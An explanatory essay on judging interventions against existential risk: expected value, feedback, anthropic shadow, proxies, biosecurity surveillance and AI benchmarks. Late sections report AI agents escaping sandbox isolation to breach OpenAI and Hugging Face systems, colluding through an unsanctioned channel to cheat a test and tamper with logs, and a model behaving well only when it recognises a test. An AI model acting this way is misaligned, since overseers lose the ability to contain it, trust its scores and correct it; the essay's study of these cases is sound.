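# How to Judge Which Interventions Reduce Existential Risk

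## What it means to judge an existential-risk intervention

An existential-risk intervention is any action meant to lower the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term prospects. It may be a research programme, a law, a grant or a campaign, and the threat may be an asteroid, a pandemic, a nuclear war or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Judging such an intervention means estimating whether it raises or lowers that chance, by how much, and whether the same money would have lowered it more if spent elsewhere. People who make these judgements almost never find out whether they were right, because no such catastrophe has happened and one might leave nobody to learn from it.

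The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, distinguished disasters that end or permanently cripple humanity from those it can recover from. He argued that people had learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and wars by trial and error, but had no such practice with disasters of the first kind. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in part to study these risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that reducing existential risk should be the dominant concern whenever someone acts for humankind as a whole. From the 2010s on, funders and researchers had to choose among actual projects. One of the funders, Open Philanthropy, began as a project within the charity evaluator GiveWell, later became independent,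 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It started funding AI safety in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). In 2026 it invited proposals for preventing engineered biological threats and for responding to them if prevention fails.

### The terms

*Existential risk* means the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's long-term prospects. A nuclear war, however terrible, meets this definition only if humanity never recovers. Bostrom sorts the outcomes into four classes: humanity goes extinct early, survives but stagnates permanently, reaches the limits of technology in a form that wastes nearly everything it could have achieved, or starts well at that stage but later ruins itself. Whether humanity goes extinct or stagnates is a question of fact, but whether a rich and lasting future is still a waste depends on one's values. Two people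 can therefore agree about every consequence of a policy and still disagree about whether it lowered existential risk.

"Chance" here means how strongly a reasonable person would expect the event on present evidence. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work, ordered a study. Physicists now know that no such fire was possible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because the people in charge could go only by what they knew. The study changed only what the bomb's builders had reason to expect. Much research on existential risk also works by changing expectations, and its value lies in what people do differently once they know more.

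The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a hypothetical project with a 1% chance of preventing 10,000 deaths and otherwise no effect has an expected value of 100 lives saved. If the project also had a 0.5% chance of causing 30,000 deaths, the expected harm would be 150 lives, and the total would fall to minus 50.

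The *sign* of an intervention is positive if its overall effect is good and negative if it is bad. The invented project has a negative sign in expectation, even though it will most likely do nothing and is twice as likely to help as to harm.

The *counterfactual effect* of an intervention is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation pays for an asteroid telescope that a space agency would otherwise have built a year later. The counterfactual effect is one extra year of observation, which may be worth having but is much less than the telescope's total contribution.

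### From action to value

Any claim that an intervention is worthwhile rests on a chain. The action produces an intermediate result: a treaty, a stockpile of masks, a published safety technique. The result changes the probability of a catastrophe. And the change in probability has a value, which depends on what humanity would otherwise lose. As a formula:

benefit = (risk without the action − risk with it) × value of avoiding the catastrophe

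The bracket is the amount by which the intervention lowers the probability of catastrophe, compared with what would have happened without it. If a grant cut the risk of extinction this century from 2.0% to 1.9%, the bracket would equal 0.001, and the expected benefit would be eight million lives, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. If the grant raised the risk to 2.1%, the benefit would be minus eight million lives. The formula leaves out effects unrelated to the catastrophe, such as preventing ordinary influenza through cleaner indoor air, and a full judgement has to add those separately.

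An evaluation can count only people now alive, but most writers on existential risk also count future people. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, so at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length are possible. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save at least a hundred million lives in expectation. He considers this estimate conservative because it ignores settlement beyond Earth.

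That calculation assumes that humanity gets a long future if it avoids the catastrophe in question. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of reducing existential risk, examines what happens when other catastrophes may follow. In its simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the world is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

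If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the drop in risk is f × r. Surviving this century is worth v/r, which includes the value of the century itself and the expected value of later ones. The benefit is the product of the two, f × v, which doesn't depend on r. In this model, a higher risk makes the drop in risk larger and the expected future shorter, and the two effects offset each other exactly. For example, halving a 20% risk gains 0.1 × 5v, or half a century's value, and halving a 2% risk gains 0.01 × 50v, which is the same amount.

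The result depends on the assumption that the risk stays high indefinitely. If a much safer era follows a few dangerous centuries, surviving this century is worth far more. *High risk, low reward* finds that hypothesis poorly supported. Bostrom gives reasons to expect greater safety later. Self-sustaining space colonies would prevent a disaster on one planet from killing everyone, and fewer dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered. The dispute hardly matters when comparing two projects that would make the same catastrophe less likely in the same period, because the value of surviving is the same for both and cancels out. It matters a great deal to a donor comparing either project with a charity that saves children now.

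### Four questions that people run together

People arguing about priorities often conflate four questions: how large the risk is, whether the intervention changes it, whether that change is an increase or a decrease, and whether another use of the money would do more.

Estimates of a risk's size get most of the attention. Asteroid estimates can draw on a physical record, but estimates of human-made threats have nothing comparable. Bostrom cited an estimate that an asteroid a kilometre or more across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, though extinction would probably take a larger one. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, concludes that extinction from threats that don't come from human activity is extremely unlikely, and that the risk from human-made threats is far more uncertain. When Bostrom wrote in 2013, people who had studied the matter typically put the total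 risk for this century at 10–20%, though he added that such estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement. Even a correct estimate of a threat's size doesn't show whether an intervention would reduce it, and a 10% risk that nobody can affect is no reason to fund anything.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) breaks the probability of extinction from a given threat into a product, p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then grows to global scale despite the response, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 1%, p is 0.02%. Halving any factor halves p, but lowering a factor by five percentage points would halve p if the factor were c and reduce it by only a quarter if it were g.

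For example, if a large asteroid causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe will very likely be global, so g is close to 1 and money spent on keeping the damage from spreading would be wasted. Scanning the sky for asteroids and deflecting them lowers c, and securing food production lowers e. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues remark that the most concerning risk is not necessarily the most valuable one to act on.

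It is easy to forget that an intervention might increase existential risk, because the people who design it intend it to help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which slow the disease but might also delay research on a treatment, and might accidentally make it harder for malicious groups to act. Bostrom worried more broadly that talk of speculative dangers could serve as a pretext for aggression or for oppressive security bureaucracies, and so increase existential risk on net. Evidence that a project has a large effect does not show whether it raises or lowers risk, so it is not enough to recommend the project.

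The last question is how a project compares with other uses of the money, and a project can do well on the other questions but fail this one. Suppose that spending $10 million on one project lowers the risk by one in a million, and spending the same sum on another lowers it by three in a million. The first project is beneficial but is the wrong choice for a donor who can afford only one. Coefficient Giving compares whole causes by importance (how many individuals the problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further funding can contribute to progress), and treats these as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness. They correspond fairly well to three of the four questions. The remaining question, whether the project moves the risk in the right direction, has no criterion of its own, and the definition of tractability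 assumes that the money helps.

### A vaccination charity and a pandemic project

Outside existential risk, researchers can sometimes check most of the chain. New Incentives is a charity that pays small sums of cash to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring their infants for routine vaccinations. Between 2017 and 2020, independent researchers randomly assigned 167 clinics to run the programme or serve as controls, and collected data from the caregivers of 5,173 children. New Incentives reports that about a quarter of children in the control group were fully vaccinated, compared with just over half where the programme ran. Vaccination rates also rose in the control areas during the study, and the control group let the researchers subtract that rise, which a before-and-after comparison would have credited to the charity.

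GiveWell (2025) estimated the remaining links, from vaccination to survival, for a grant of about $17 million covering 2021 to 2023. The programme used the grant to enrol about 910,000 children. GiveWell estimates that 76% of them would have received their vaccines anyway, so the grant made a difference to vaccination for the other 24%, about 218,000 children. It estimates that an unvaccinated child has a 6.1% chance of dying from a vaccine-preventable disease before the age of five, and assumes that vaccines reduce that risk by 55%. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 7,300 deaths averted. GiveWell's own total is about 7,900, or one death averted for every $2,100, after further adjustments, including for deaths prevented later in life and for the grant's effect on other funders' spending.

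Nobody counted those 7,900 deaths. GiveWell says that since making the grants it has still learned little about how far vaccination rates would have risen without the programme, or how well vaccines work in northern Nigeria, where storage is difficult. But researchers know how to investigate such questions, because the outcome is common. Vaccine-preventable diseases account for 40% of deaths among Nigerian children under five, according to IDinsight's *New evidence conditional cash transfers increase immunization coverage*. GiveWell could also discover that its original forecast was wrong. In 2020 it expected to pay about $3,900 per death averted, and it revised that figure mainly because it observed a cost of $18 per enrolled child instead of the $38 it had expected.

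Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* offers funding for clean air and personal protective equipment, among other things. To protect against engineered pandemics, a grant might pay for a stockpile of better masks for the workers who keep power, water and food supplies running. Auditors can count the masks, and engineers can test how well they filter. A trial could even measure whether people who wear them catch fewer ordinary infections. In these respects, the project resembles the vaccination charity.

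The resemblance ends at the next step, which is to estimate how much the grant lowers the probability that an engineered pathogen kills everyone or permanently breaks civilisation. That estimate depends on how likely anyone is to make and release such a pathogen, whether it would spread in a way that masks can block, whether an attacker who knew about the stockpile would choose a different agent, and whether a society whose essential workers stayed healthy would survive. Testing the estimate would require a second world without the masks as a control group. If decades pass without such a pandemic, the same would probably have happened without the grant.

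For this reason, funders who work on both kinds of problem treat them differently. When Coefficient Giving aims to make a global catastrophe from bioterrorism less likely, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating" and relies more on choosing intermediate goals, comparing projects qualitatively and ranking them against one another.

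## Why outcomes give almost no feedback

People have never experienced an existential disaster, and Bostrom argued in 2002 that they can never learn from one, because it would leave either no survivors or no way to recover. He concluded that people must foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before a disaster shows the need for it. He also thought that human fear is probably a poor guide to the size of these threats, because nobody has witnessed such a disaster.

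His argument explains why people can't learn from the catastrophe itself. In most years no catastrophe happens, and people who fund prevention can learn almost nothing from that either.

### What feedback requires

To learn from results, a person has to see outcomes often enough to tell a pattern from chance, and early enough to change course. She also needs a way to separate the effect of her own action from everything else. The trial of New Incentives' vaccination programme met all these conditions, because researchers could compare thousands of children with a control group within about three years.

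A project to prevent nuclear war gets almost no feedback from outcomes. It aims to lower the probability of war, which nobody can observe. A year without nuclear war looks the same whether the chance of war that year was 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000. A doctor can't tell from a single patient how well a treatment works either, but she can treat a thousand patients and count how many recover. There is only one humanity, and we can't treat the years of its history as repeated trials because the arsenals, governments and warning systems of 1962 were different from today's.

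The effects of an intervention may not appear until after the people who approved it have retired. A biosecurity grant, for example, might matter only in an outbreak decades from now. Even if a risk had clearly fallen, it would be hard to tell why. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence, arms-control treaties, public revulsion and luck may all have contributed, but we can't isolate the effect of the treaties because we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without them.

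### What a century without catastrophe would show

Suppose that the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, and that an intervention, if it works, cuts it to 0.09%. Removing a tenth of the total risk would be an extraordinary achievement. The chance of surviving a century is about 90.5% if the intervention failed and 91.4% if it worked, so survival is only about 1.01 times as likely if it worked. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, someone who began the century 50% confident that the intervention worked should end it 50.25% confident.

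For small annual risks, the factor is

e^((r₀ − r₁) × t)

where r₀ is the annual risk without the reduction, r₁ is the annual risk with it, and t is the number of years. To favour success by a factor of 10, the quiet period would have to last about 23,000 years. Humanity would almost certainly not live to collect that evidence. Even at the reduced risk of 0.09% a year, the chance of surviving for 23,000 years is about one in a billion.

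Extinction would also provide little evidence about whether the intervention had worked. An observer on another planet who started at 50% and watched humanity die out during the century should lower her estimate only to 47.5%, because extinction was only slightly less likely with the intervention than without it. A trial on whole worlds would need about 16,000 with the intervention and 16,000 without, all watched for a century, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

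Larger effects are easier to detect, but survival is still weak evidence of them. If the risk were 1% a year and an intervention halved it, surviving a century would be 1.65 times as likely as if the intervention had done nothing. It would take about 460 years of survival for that ratio to reach 10. Harm is just as hard to detect. An intervention that raised the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.11% would still leave an 89.6% chance of a century without catastrophe, which its supporters could cite as evidence that it worked.

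### What 200,000 years of survival shows

A long enough survival record does rule out high risks. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to bound the total risk from all natural causes, including unknown ones. It assumes a constant extinction rate, μ, per year, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and rules out values of μ that would make humanity's survival too unlikely. If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be roughly one in a million, so the paper excludes higher rates with near certainty. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, which gives a tighter bound with only modest confidence.

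The bound depends on when the record begins:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk below, with modest confidence | Annual risk below, with near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

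Other evidence is consistent with the ceiling. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well under the ceiling. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Humans also lived through an eruption 74,000 years ago that was much larger than 1,000 cubic kilometres, and communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it. The ceiling can therefore hold even though recent work suggests that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years.

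If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 87,000, interventions that eliminated every natural cause would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so it leaves out those from human inventions. To show how much that could matter, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". By his estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious upper limit. Applied to the roughly 80 years of the nuclear age, the same formula rules out only extinction risks above about 3% a year, and with modest confidence. For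 a technology invented five years ago, it rules out almost no level of risk.

### Whether survivors see a biased record

Some researchers think even the natural record is misleading, because people can't find a catastrophe in their past that would have prevented them from existing. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calls the set of histories that no observer could have an "anthropic shadow", and argues that it makes people underestimate how often very destructive events happen.

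Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and leaves humanity a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, 50, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance is one in two, which is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. This factor grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can take no assurance from history about events that would certainly kill everyone.

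The physicists Hut and Rees argued that collider experiments could not destroy the planet, because the Earth and the Moon have survived billions of years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if they had been destroyed, nobody would be here to report it. This selection bias is worst for hazards known mainly from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. It is smaller for hazards that astronomers can also study elsewhere, such as exploding stars in other galaxies.

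Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the effect would undermine their own bound. A species might need a long time to develop science, so any species able to date its own fossils would find a long history behind it, however dangerous the world was. In most of their models the correction was small, because with a high extinction rate, the few species to develop science would be those that did so unusually fast, and they would find a short history. For the simplest model, even the most extreme correction changes the bound by less than a factor of two. The bound fails only if developing science takes a nearly fixed period of about 200,000 years, with almost no chance of doing so sooner. They find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

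Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the correction altogether. He accepts that people who knew the true chance of an eruption was one in two should expect to find eruptions in only one period in eleven of their own past. But real researchers don't know the chance and have to infer it from the record, so for them, having survived is evidence that eruptions are rare.

Suppose the chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%, and the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption. One hypothesis is that the chance of an eruption per period is one in eleven, and another is that it is one in two. The probability of surviving all eleven periods is about 39% under the first hypothesis and 0.14% under the second, so survival favours the first by a factor of about 280. Given survival, finding one eruption in the record favours the second by a factor of about 4, which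 is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, the two factors favour the first hypothesis by about 70 to 1. This is exactly the ratio that one head in eleven coin tosses would give if the same two hypotheses were about the chance of heads.

Thomas uses a thought experiment to argue that the estimate should not depend on whether the observer was in danger. A Martian studying the same record, whose survival never depended on Earth's volcanoes, would estimate the chance of an eruption from how often eruptions occurred. An Earthling who knows the same facts about both planets has no extra evidence about volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate. On this view, the original formula of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues needs no correction. Thomas concedes that one step is open to dispute, because philosophers disagree about how to reason when chance events also determine how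 many observers exist. The dispute matters little in practice for the bound on natural risk, which barely changes under either treatment in any model that allows science to arrive early.

### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so they can supply some of the repeated observations we lack. If every catastrophe of a given kind begins with an incident that people may fail to contain, the annual risk is the number of such incidents per year multiplied by the chance that one becomes a catastrophe. Historians can count the incidents, but estimating the chance of escalation still requires judgement.

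Estimates of the risk of nuclear war depend heavily on that judgement. In 1979 a training tape caused screens at the American air-defence command to show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. A 2014 catalogue from Chatham House, a London research institute, lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, or about one every three years. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the annual risk was about 0.3%. If each had a 10% chance, it was about 3%. The catalogue doesn't contain enough evidence to choose between these figures. Petrov's decision may mean that people in the system catch its errors, or that one man's scepticism happened to prevent a war. Estimating the risk of extinction also requires the probability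 that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and there are no past cases to base that on.

AI has begun to produce incidents of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risk, published another 91 pages, although Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July.

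*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, copies of a model working through tasks on their own, communicated through an unsanctioned channel even though each ran in a separate environment. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had first appeared more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

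The incident gave OpenAI real feedback about safeguards. OpenAI learned that its isolation could fail, that agents in separate environments could still cooperate, and that its staff had not followed up earlier signs. The implications for extinction are much less clear. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI maintained that the models were only trying to solve the test. Someone who thinks the larger danger is remote can point out that the agents showed no wish to harm anyone, while someone who thinks it is close can answer that they broke into another company for a test score, and that a system with more at stake might go further. Nobody observed what these agents would have done if their task had required lasting control over people, or whether people could then have stopped them, and the disagreement about existential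 risk is mostly about those later steps. The test also used reduced safeguards, so its rate of escapes may not carry over to ordinary use.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including the motives behind the behaviour and how training produced those motives. Logs would improve the count of incidents and help engineers fix particular failures, but they wouldn't show how likely an incident is to grow into a catastrophe. A falling count could mean either that agents were behaving better or that they had become harder to catch.

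### Asteroids, where people can count the hazard

Asteroids are the exception, because astronomers can now look for the objects themselves instead of judging the danger from craters. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and it reached that target around 2011.

To know that it had found 90%, NASA had to estimate how many it had missed. Astronomers do this by checking what share of the asteroids a survey detects are already in the catalogue. If a telescope sweeps the sky and detects 100 large asteroids, 95 of them known, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. The raw ratio is too optimistic, because some orbits keep an asteroid faint or close to the Sun for years, so successive surveys often miss the same objects. To correct for this, astronomers also simulate a population of asteroids, work out which ones the telescopes would have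 detected, and adjust the estimate. They can also misjudge an asteroid's size, because a small bright asteroid can look like a large dark one in visible light. Infrared measurements help to tell them apart.

By late 2025 the catalogue held about 40,000 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes. It included more than 95% of the estimated number that are at least a kilometre across. Asteroids at least 140 metres across could devastate a region, and the catalogue included less than half of the roughly 25,000 of these. None of the known kilometre-sized asteroids is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

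These figures translate almost directly into risk. If a kilometre-sized asteroid hits Earth every 500,000 years on average, the chance of an impact is 1 in 5,000 per century before any survey. If astronomers have found 95% of these asteroids and none of those will hit, the remaining risk comes from the other 5%. The chance then falls to about 1 in 100,000, assuming that the undiscovered asteroids are no more dangerous than the rest. The share of asteroids found is a proxy, but it follows the risk unusually closely, and astronomers can update it every month. The survey lowers the estimated risk by ruling out collisions. It could also lower the actual risk by giving people time to deflect an asteroid that is on course to hit Earth, though deflection has dangers of its own.

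Cataloguing works for asteroids because the population of large ones hardly changes within a human lifetime, they obey well-understood laws of motion, and they don't react to being watched. By contrast, a laboratory can create a pathogen that did not exist last year, and nobody can list all the people who might one day release it. The method also has limits in space, because long-period comets spend nearly all their time too far from the Sun for anyone to see them. A catalogue can therefore be almost complete for asteroids and still omit most of the comets that might arrive with a year or two of warning.

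## What is measured instead of risk

Astronomers can measure something that follows asteroid risk closely, namely the share of large asteroids they have already found. Most other risks have no such close substitute, so people measure a *proxy* that lies further from the catastrophe. To choose one, a researcher picks an earlier link in the chain from action to catastrophe, such as how soon anyone would notice a new virus. She measures whether her work improves that link, and assumes that the risk falls when the link improves. In rough terms:

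reduction in risk ≈ improvement in the proxy × reduction in risk per unit of improvement

She can measure the first factor. She has to argue for the second, because nobody can observe the risk.

A proxy can fail because the second factor was close to zero from the start. For example, a campaign against a new weapon might count the states that sign a treaty, even though those states never intended to build the weapon and the states that do intend to build it have not signed.

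The second factor can also start out large and shrink once people treat the measure as a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose an inspector judges biology laboratories by how many accidents they report, and at first a low count indicates careful work. If funding then depends on the count, some laboratories will stop reporting accidents, and the count will fall while the work stays as dangerous as before. A study from before the change would have confirmed that the count was a good guide, but that result would no longer hold.

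### Adoption and effectiveness

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) describes a project's impact as adoption × effectiveness. Adoption means that people use the work, cite it or pay for it. Effectiveness means that this use lowers the risk. A team can easily find out whether it has users, and can change its product if it has none. But a project with users, citations and funding may still do nothing to reduce existential risk, which the paper calls "hidden failure". The team may have chosen a problem that has little bearing on the risk, chosen a solution that doesn't solve the problem, or carried out a good plan badly.

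An ordinary company can mostly measure its success by adoption, because its aim is to sell things. For a safety project, adoption only multiplies the work's effect. A tool that does nothing for safety has no impact even if fifty laboratories use it, and one that gives them false confidence does more harm with each new user.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, object to requiring every project to show a direct effect on risk. Accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture, expensive safety features or pressure to cut corners. Asking researchers to link their work to a particular failure favours work with a simple causal story. A popular dataset might lower risk by drawing other researchers to a neglected problem, even if nobody could trace the effect. On this view, citations are some evidence of effectiveness, but how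 strong that evidence is depends on whether the citing researchers are pursuing useful directions, which a citation count doesn't measure.

### A review of old grants

Funders have the same difficulty when they look back. The Long-Term Future Fund supports people and projects that aim to improve humanity's long-term prospects, largely by reducing existential risk. Its April 2019 round paid $875,150 to 21 grantees (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed that round and the one before it, at least two years after the fund paid the grants. He quickly searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, and judged how the project had turned out against what one might have hoped.

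| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Of the 23 he assessed, 11 met or beat expectations and six were unclear, so the success rate is between 48% and 74%, depending on how many of the unclear grants succeeded. The unclear grants received more money than any other group. Sempere at first took a lack of public results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

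One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Sempere measured the videos' views, which averaged about 20,000 before the grant and 107,000 afterwards. Brinkman and colleagues would call this a measure of adoption. Sempere remarked that the videos' value probably depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he found hard to measure.

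The counterfactual effect is also mostly missing, because Sempere looked only at funded projects and did not compare them with rejected applicants. The closest evidence comes from the organiser of a community centre in Moscow, who told him that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020.

The review found that applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed had significantly better results. Grant-makers could use this to pick projects that get finished, but not to pick projects that lower the risk once finished.

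### Finding a new virus in sewage

Biosecurity researchers can test more of the chain. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, sequences the genetic material in sewage, hoping to spot a dangerous new pathogen before it spreads widely. This metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of everything in the sample, so in principle it can detect a virus nobody has seen before, whereas most wastewater monitoring looks for particular known viruses.

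Nearly all the fragments come from something else, mainly bacteria. The review *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a 2023 result by Child and colleagues, who could assign fewer than 0.6% of fragments to viruses even after concentrating the virus particles. Most of the viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants. So an early-warning system depends on how many people must be infected before their virus shows up in the data.

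In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Microbe*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the share of sequenced fragments to expect from a virus at a given level of infection. They used a statistical model to relate sequencing data from four earlier studies to public-health estimates of how common each of 11 human viruses had been at the time.

An example with invented numbers shows why that share matters. Suppose a virus makes up one fragment in ten million when 1% of the population catches it in a week. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a week would find about 100 from the virus. If only 0.01% of people had caught it, the laboratory would expect to find one and might easily miss it. To find 100 at that stage, it would have to read a hundred times as many fragments, which would cost correspondingly more.

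Other experiments have had clear results, some of them discouraging. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found that untargeted sequencing was not sensitive enough to track the genomes of human viruses. Extracting the fragments of respiratory viruses before sequencing worked much better, but such methods mostly find pathogens that are already known. The Observatory also experimented with tracers (known pieces of genetic material) and concluded that untargeted sequencing would require prohibitively large quantities of them, according to a summary of *NAO Updates January 2025* (2025). More encouragingly, *Wastewater sequencing reveals early cryptic SARS-CoV-2 variant transmission* reports that 295 days of sewage sampling on a university campus and in the surrounding county revealed new variants of the COVID-19 virus up to 14 days earlier than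 tests on patients.

Some answers changed how the researchers saw the problem. They had become interested in aircraft sewage because long-distance travellers can spread a new pathogen around the world quickly. But McLaren (2026) notes in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that detection can depend less on whose sewage it is than on how much other microbes obscure the viruses.

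The approach is also being used more widely. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes how the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) is expanding PRISM, a programme that tests one sewage sample for many pathogens. It has £3 million over two years to extend the work to hospitals and transport hubs. During development, UKHSA tracked norovirus, the winter vomiting bug, and could tell its strains apart. In March 2026 SecureBio announced that its sequencing partnership had collected 1.3 trillion fragments. That total measures scale but is a poor target, because anyone who had to maximise it could sequence more bacteria.

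Nobody has tested the links between these results and existential risk. If infections double every four days, a warning 14 days earlier comes when there are about one-eleventh as many cases. That could make containment much easier, but only if a government acts on the warning. The 14-day figure also comes from a virus that laboratories already knew how to look for. A pathogen able to threaten humanity's survival might leave little trace in sewage, or make people ill so fast that hospitals would notice it just as early. In the product c × g × e from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, early warning mainly lowers g, the chance that an outbreak becomes global despite the response. A norovirus trial can't measure that reduction. The tests can help a funder choose between sewage and nasal swabs, which SecureBio also collects, but they help much less in choosing between either of these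 and a stockpile of masks.

### Safety benchmarks for AI

AI researchers commonly measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks on which models are scored. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether benchmarks meant to measure safety actually measure a model's general capability. If they do, scores will rise as companies build larger models, even if no one works on safety.

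They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that varies most between models, to compute one capabilities score per model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They compared the ranking of models by this score with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and they treated anything below 40% as low.

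Two of the benchmarks measured how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, which is one common meaning of "alignment". MT-Bench, which uses another AI model to judge answers to 80 conversation questions, had a correlation of 78.7% with capabilities. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models, had a correlation of 62.1%. The correlations with the amount of computation used in training were nearly the same. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench looked much like another capability test. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher and advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

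Their result is mainly about the counterfactual effect. If a score rises whenever models grow, a safety team can't take credit for the rise. The property it measures may still matter, since a model that understands instructions better will probably cause fewer accidents. People unsurprisingly prefer answers from cleverer chatbots, but a test of deception might give quite different results. Scores assigned by coin toss would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues point out.

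The study covered models such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, which are now old. A different problem appeared in 2025, when the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that was associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

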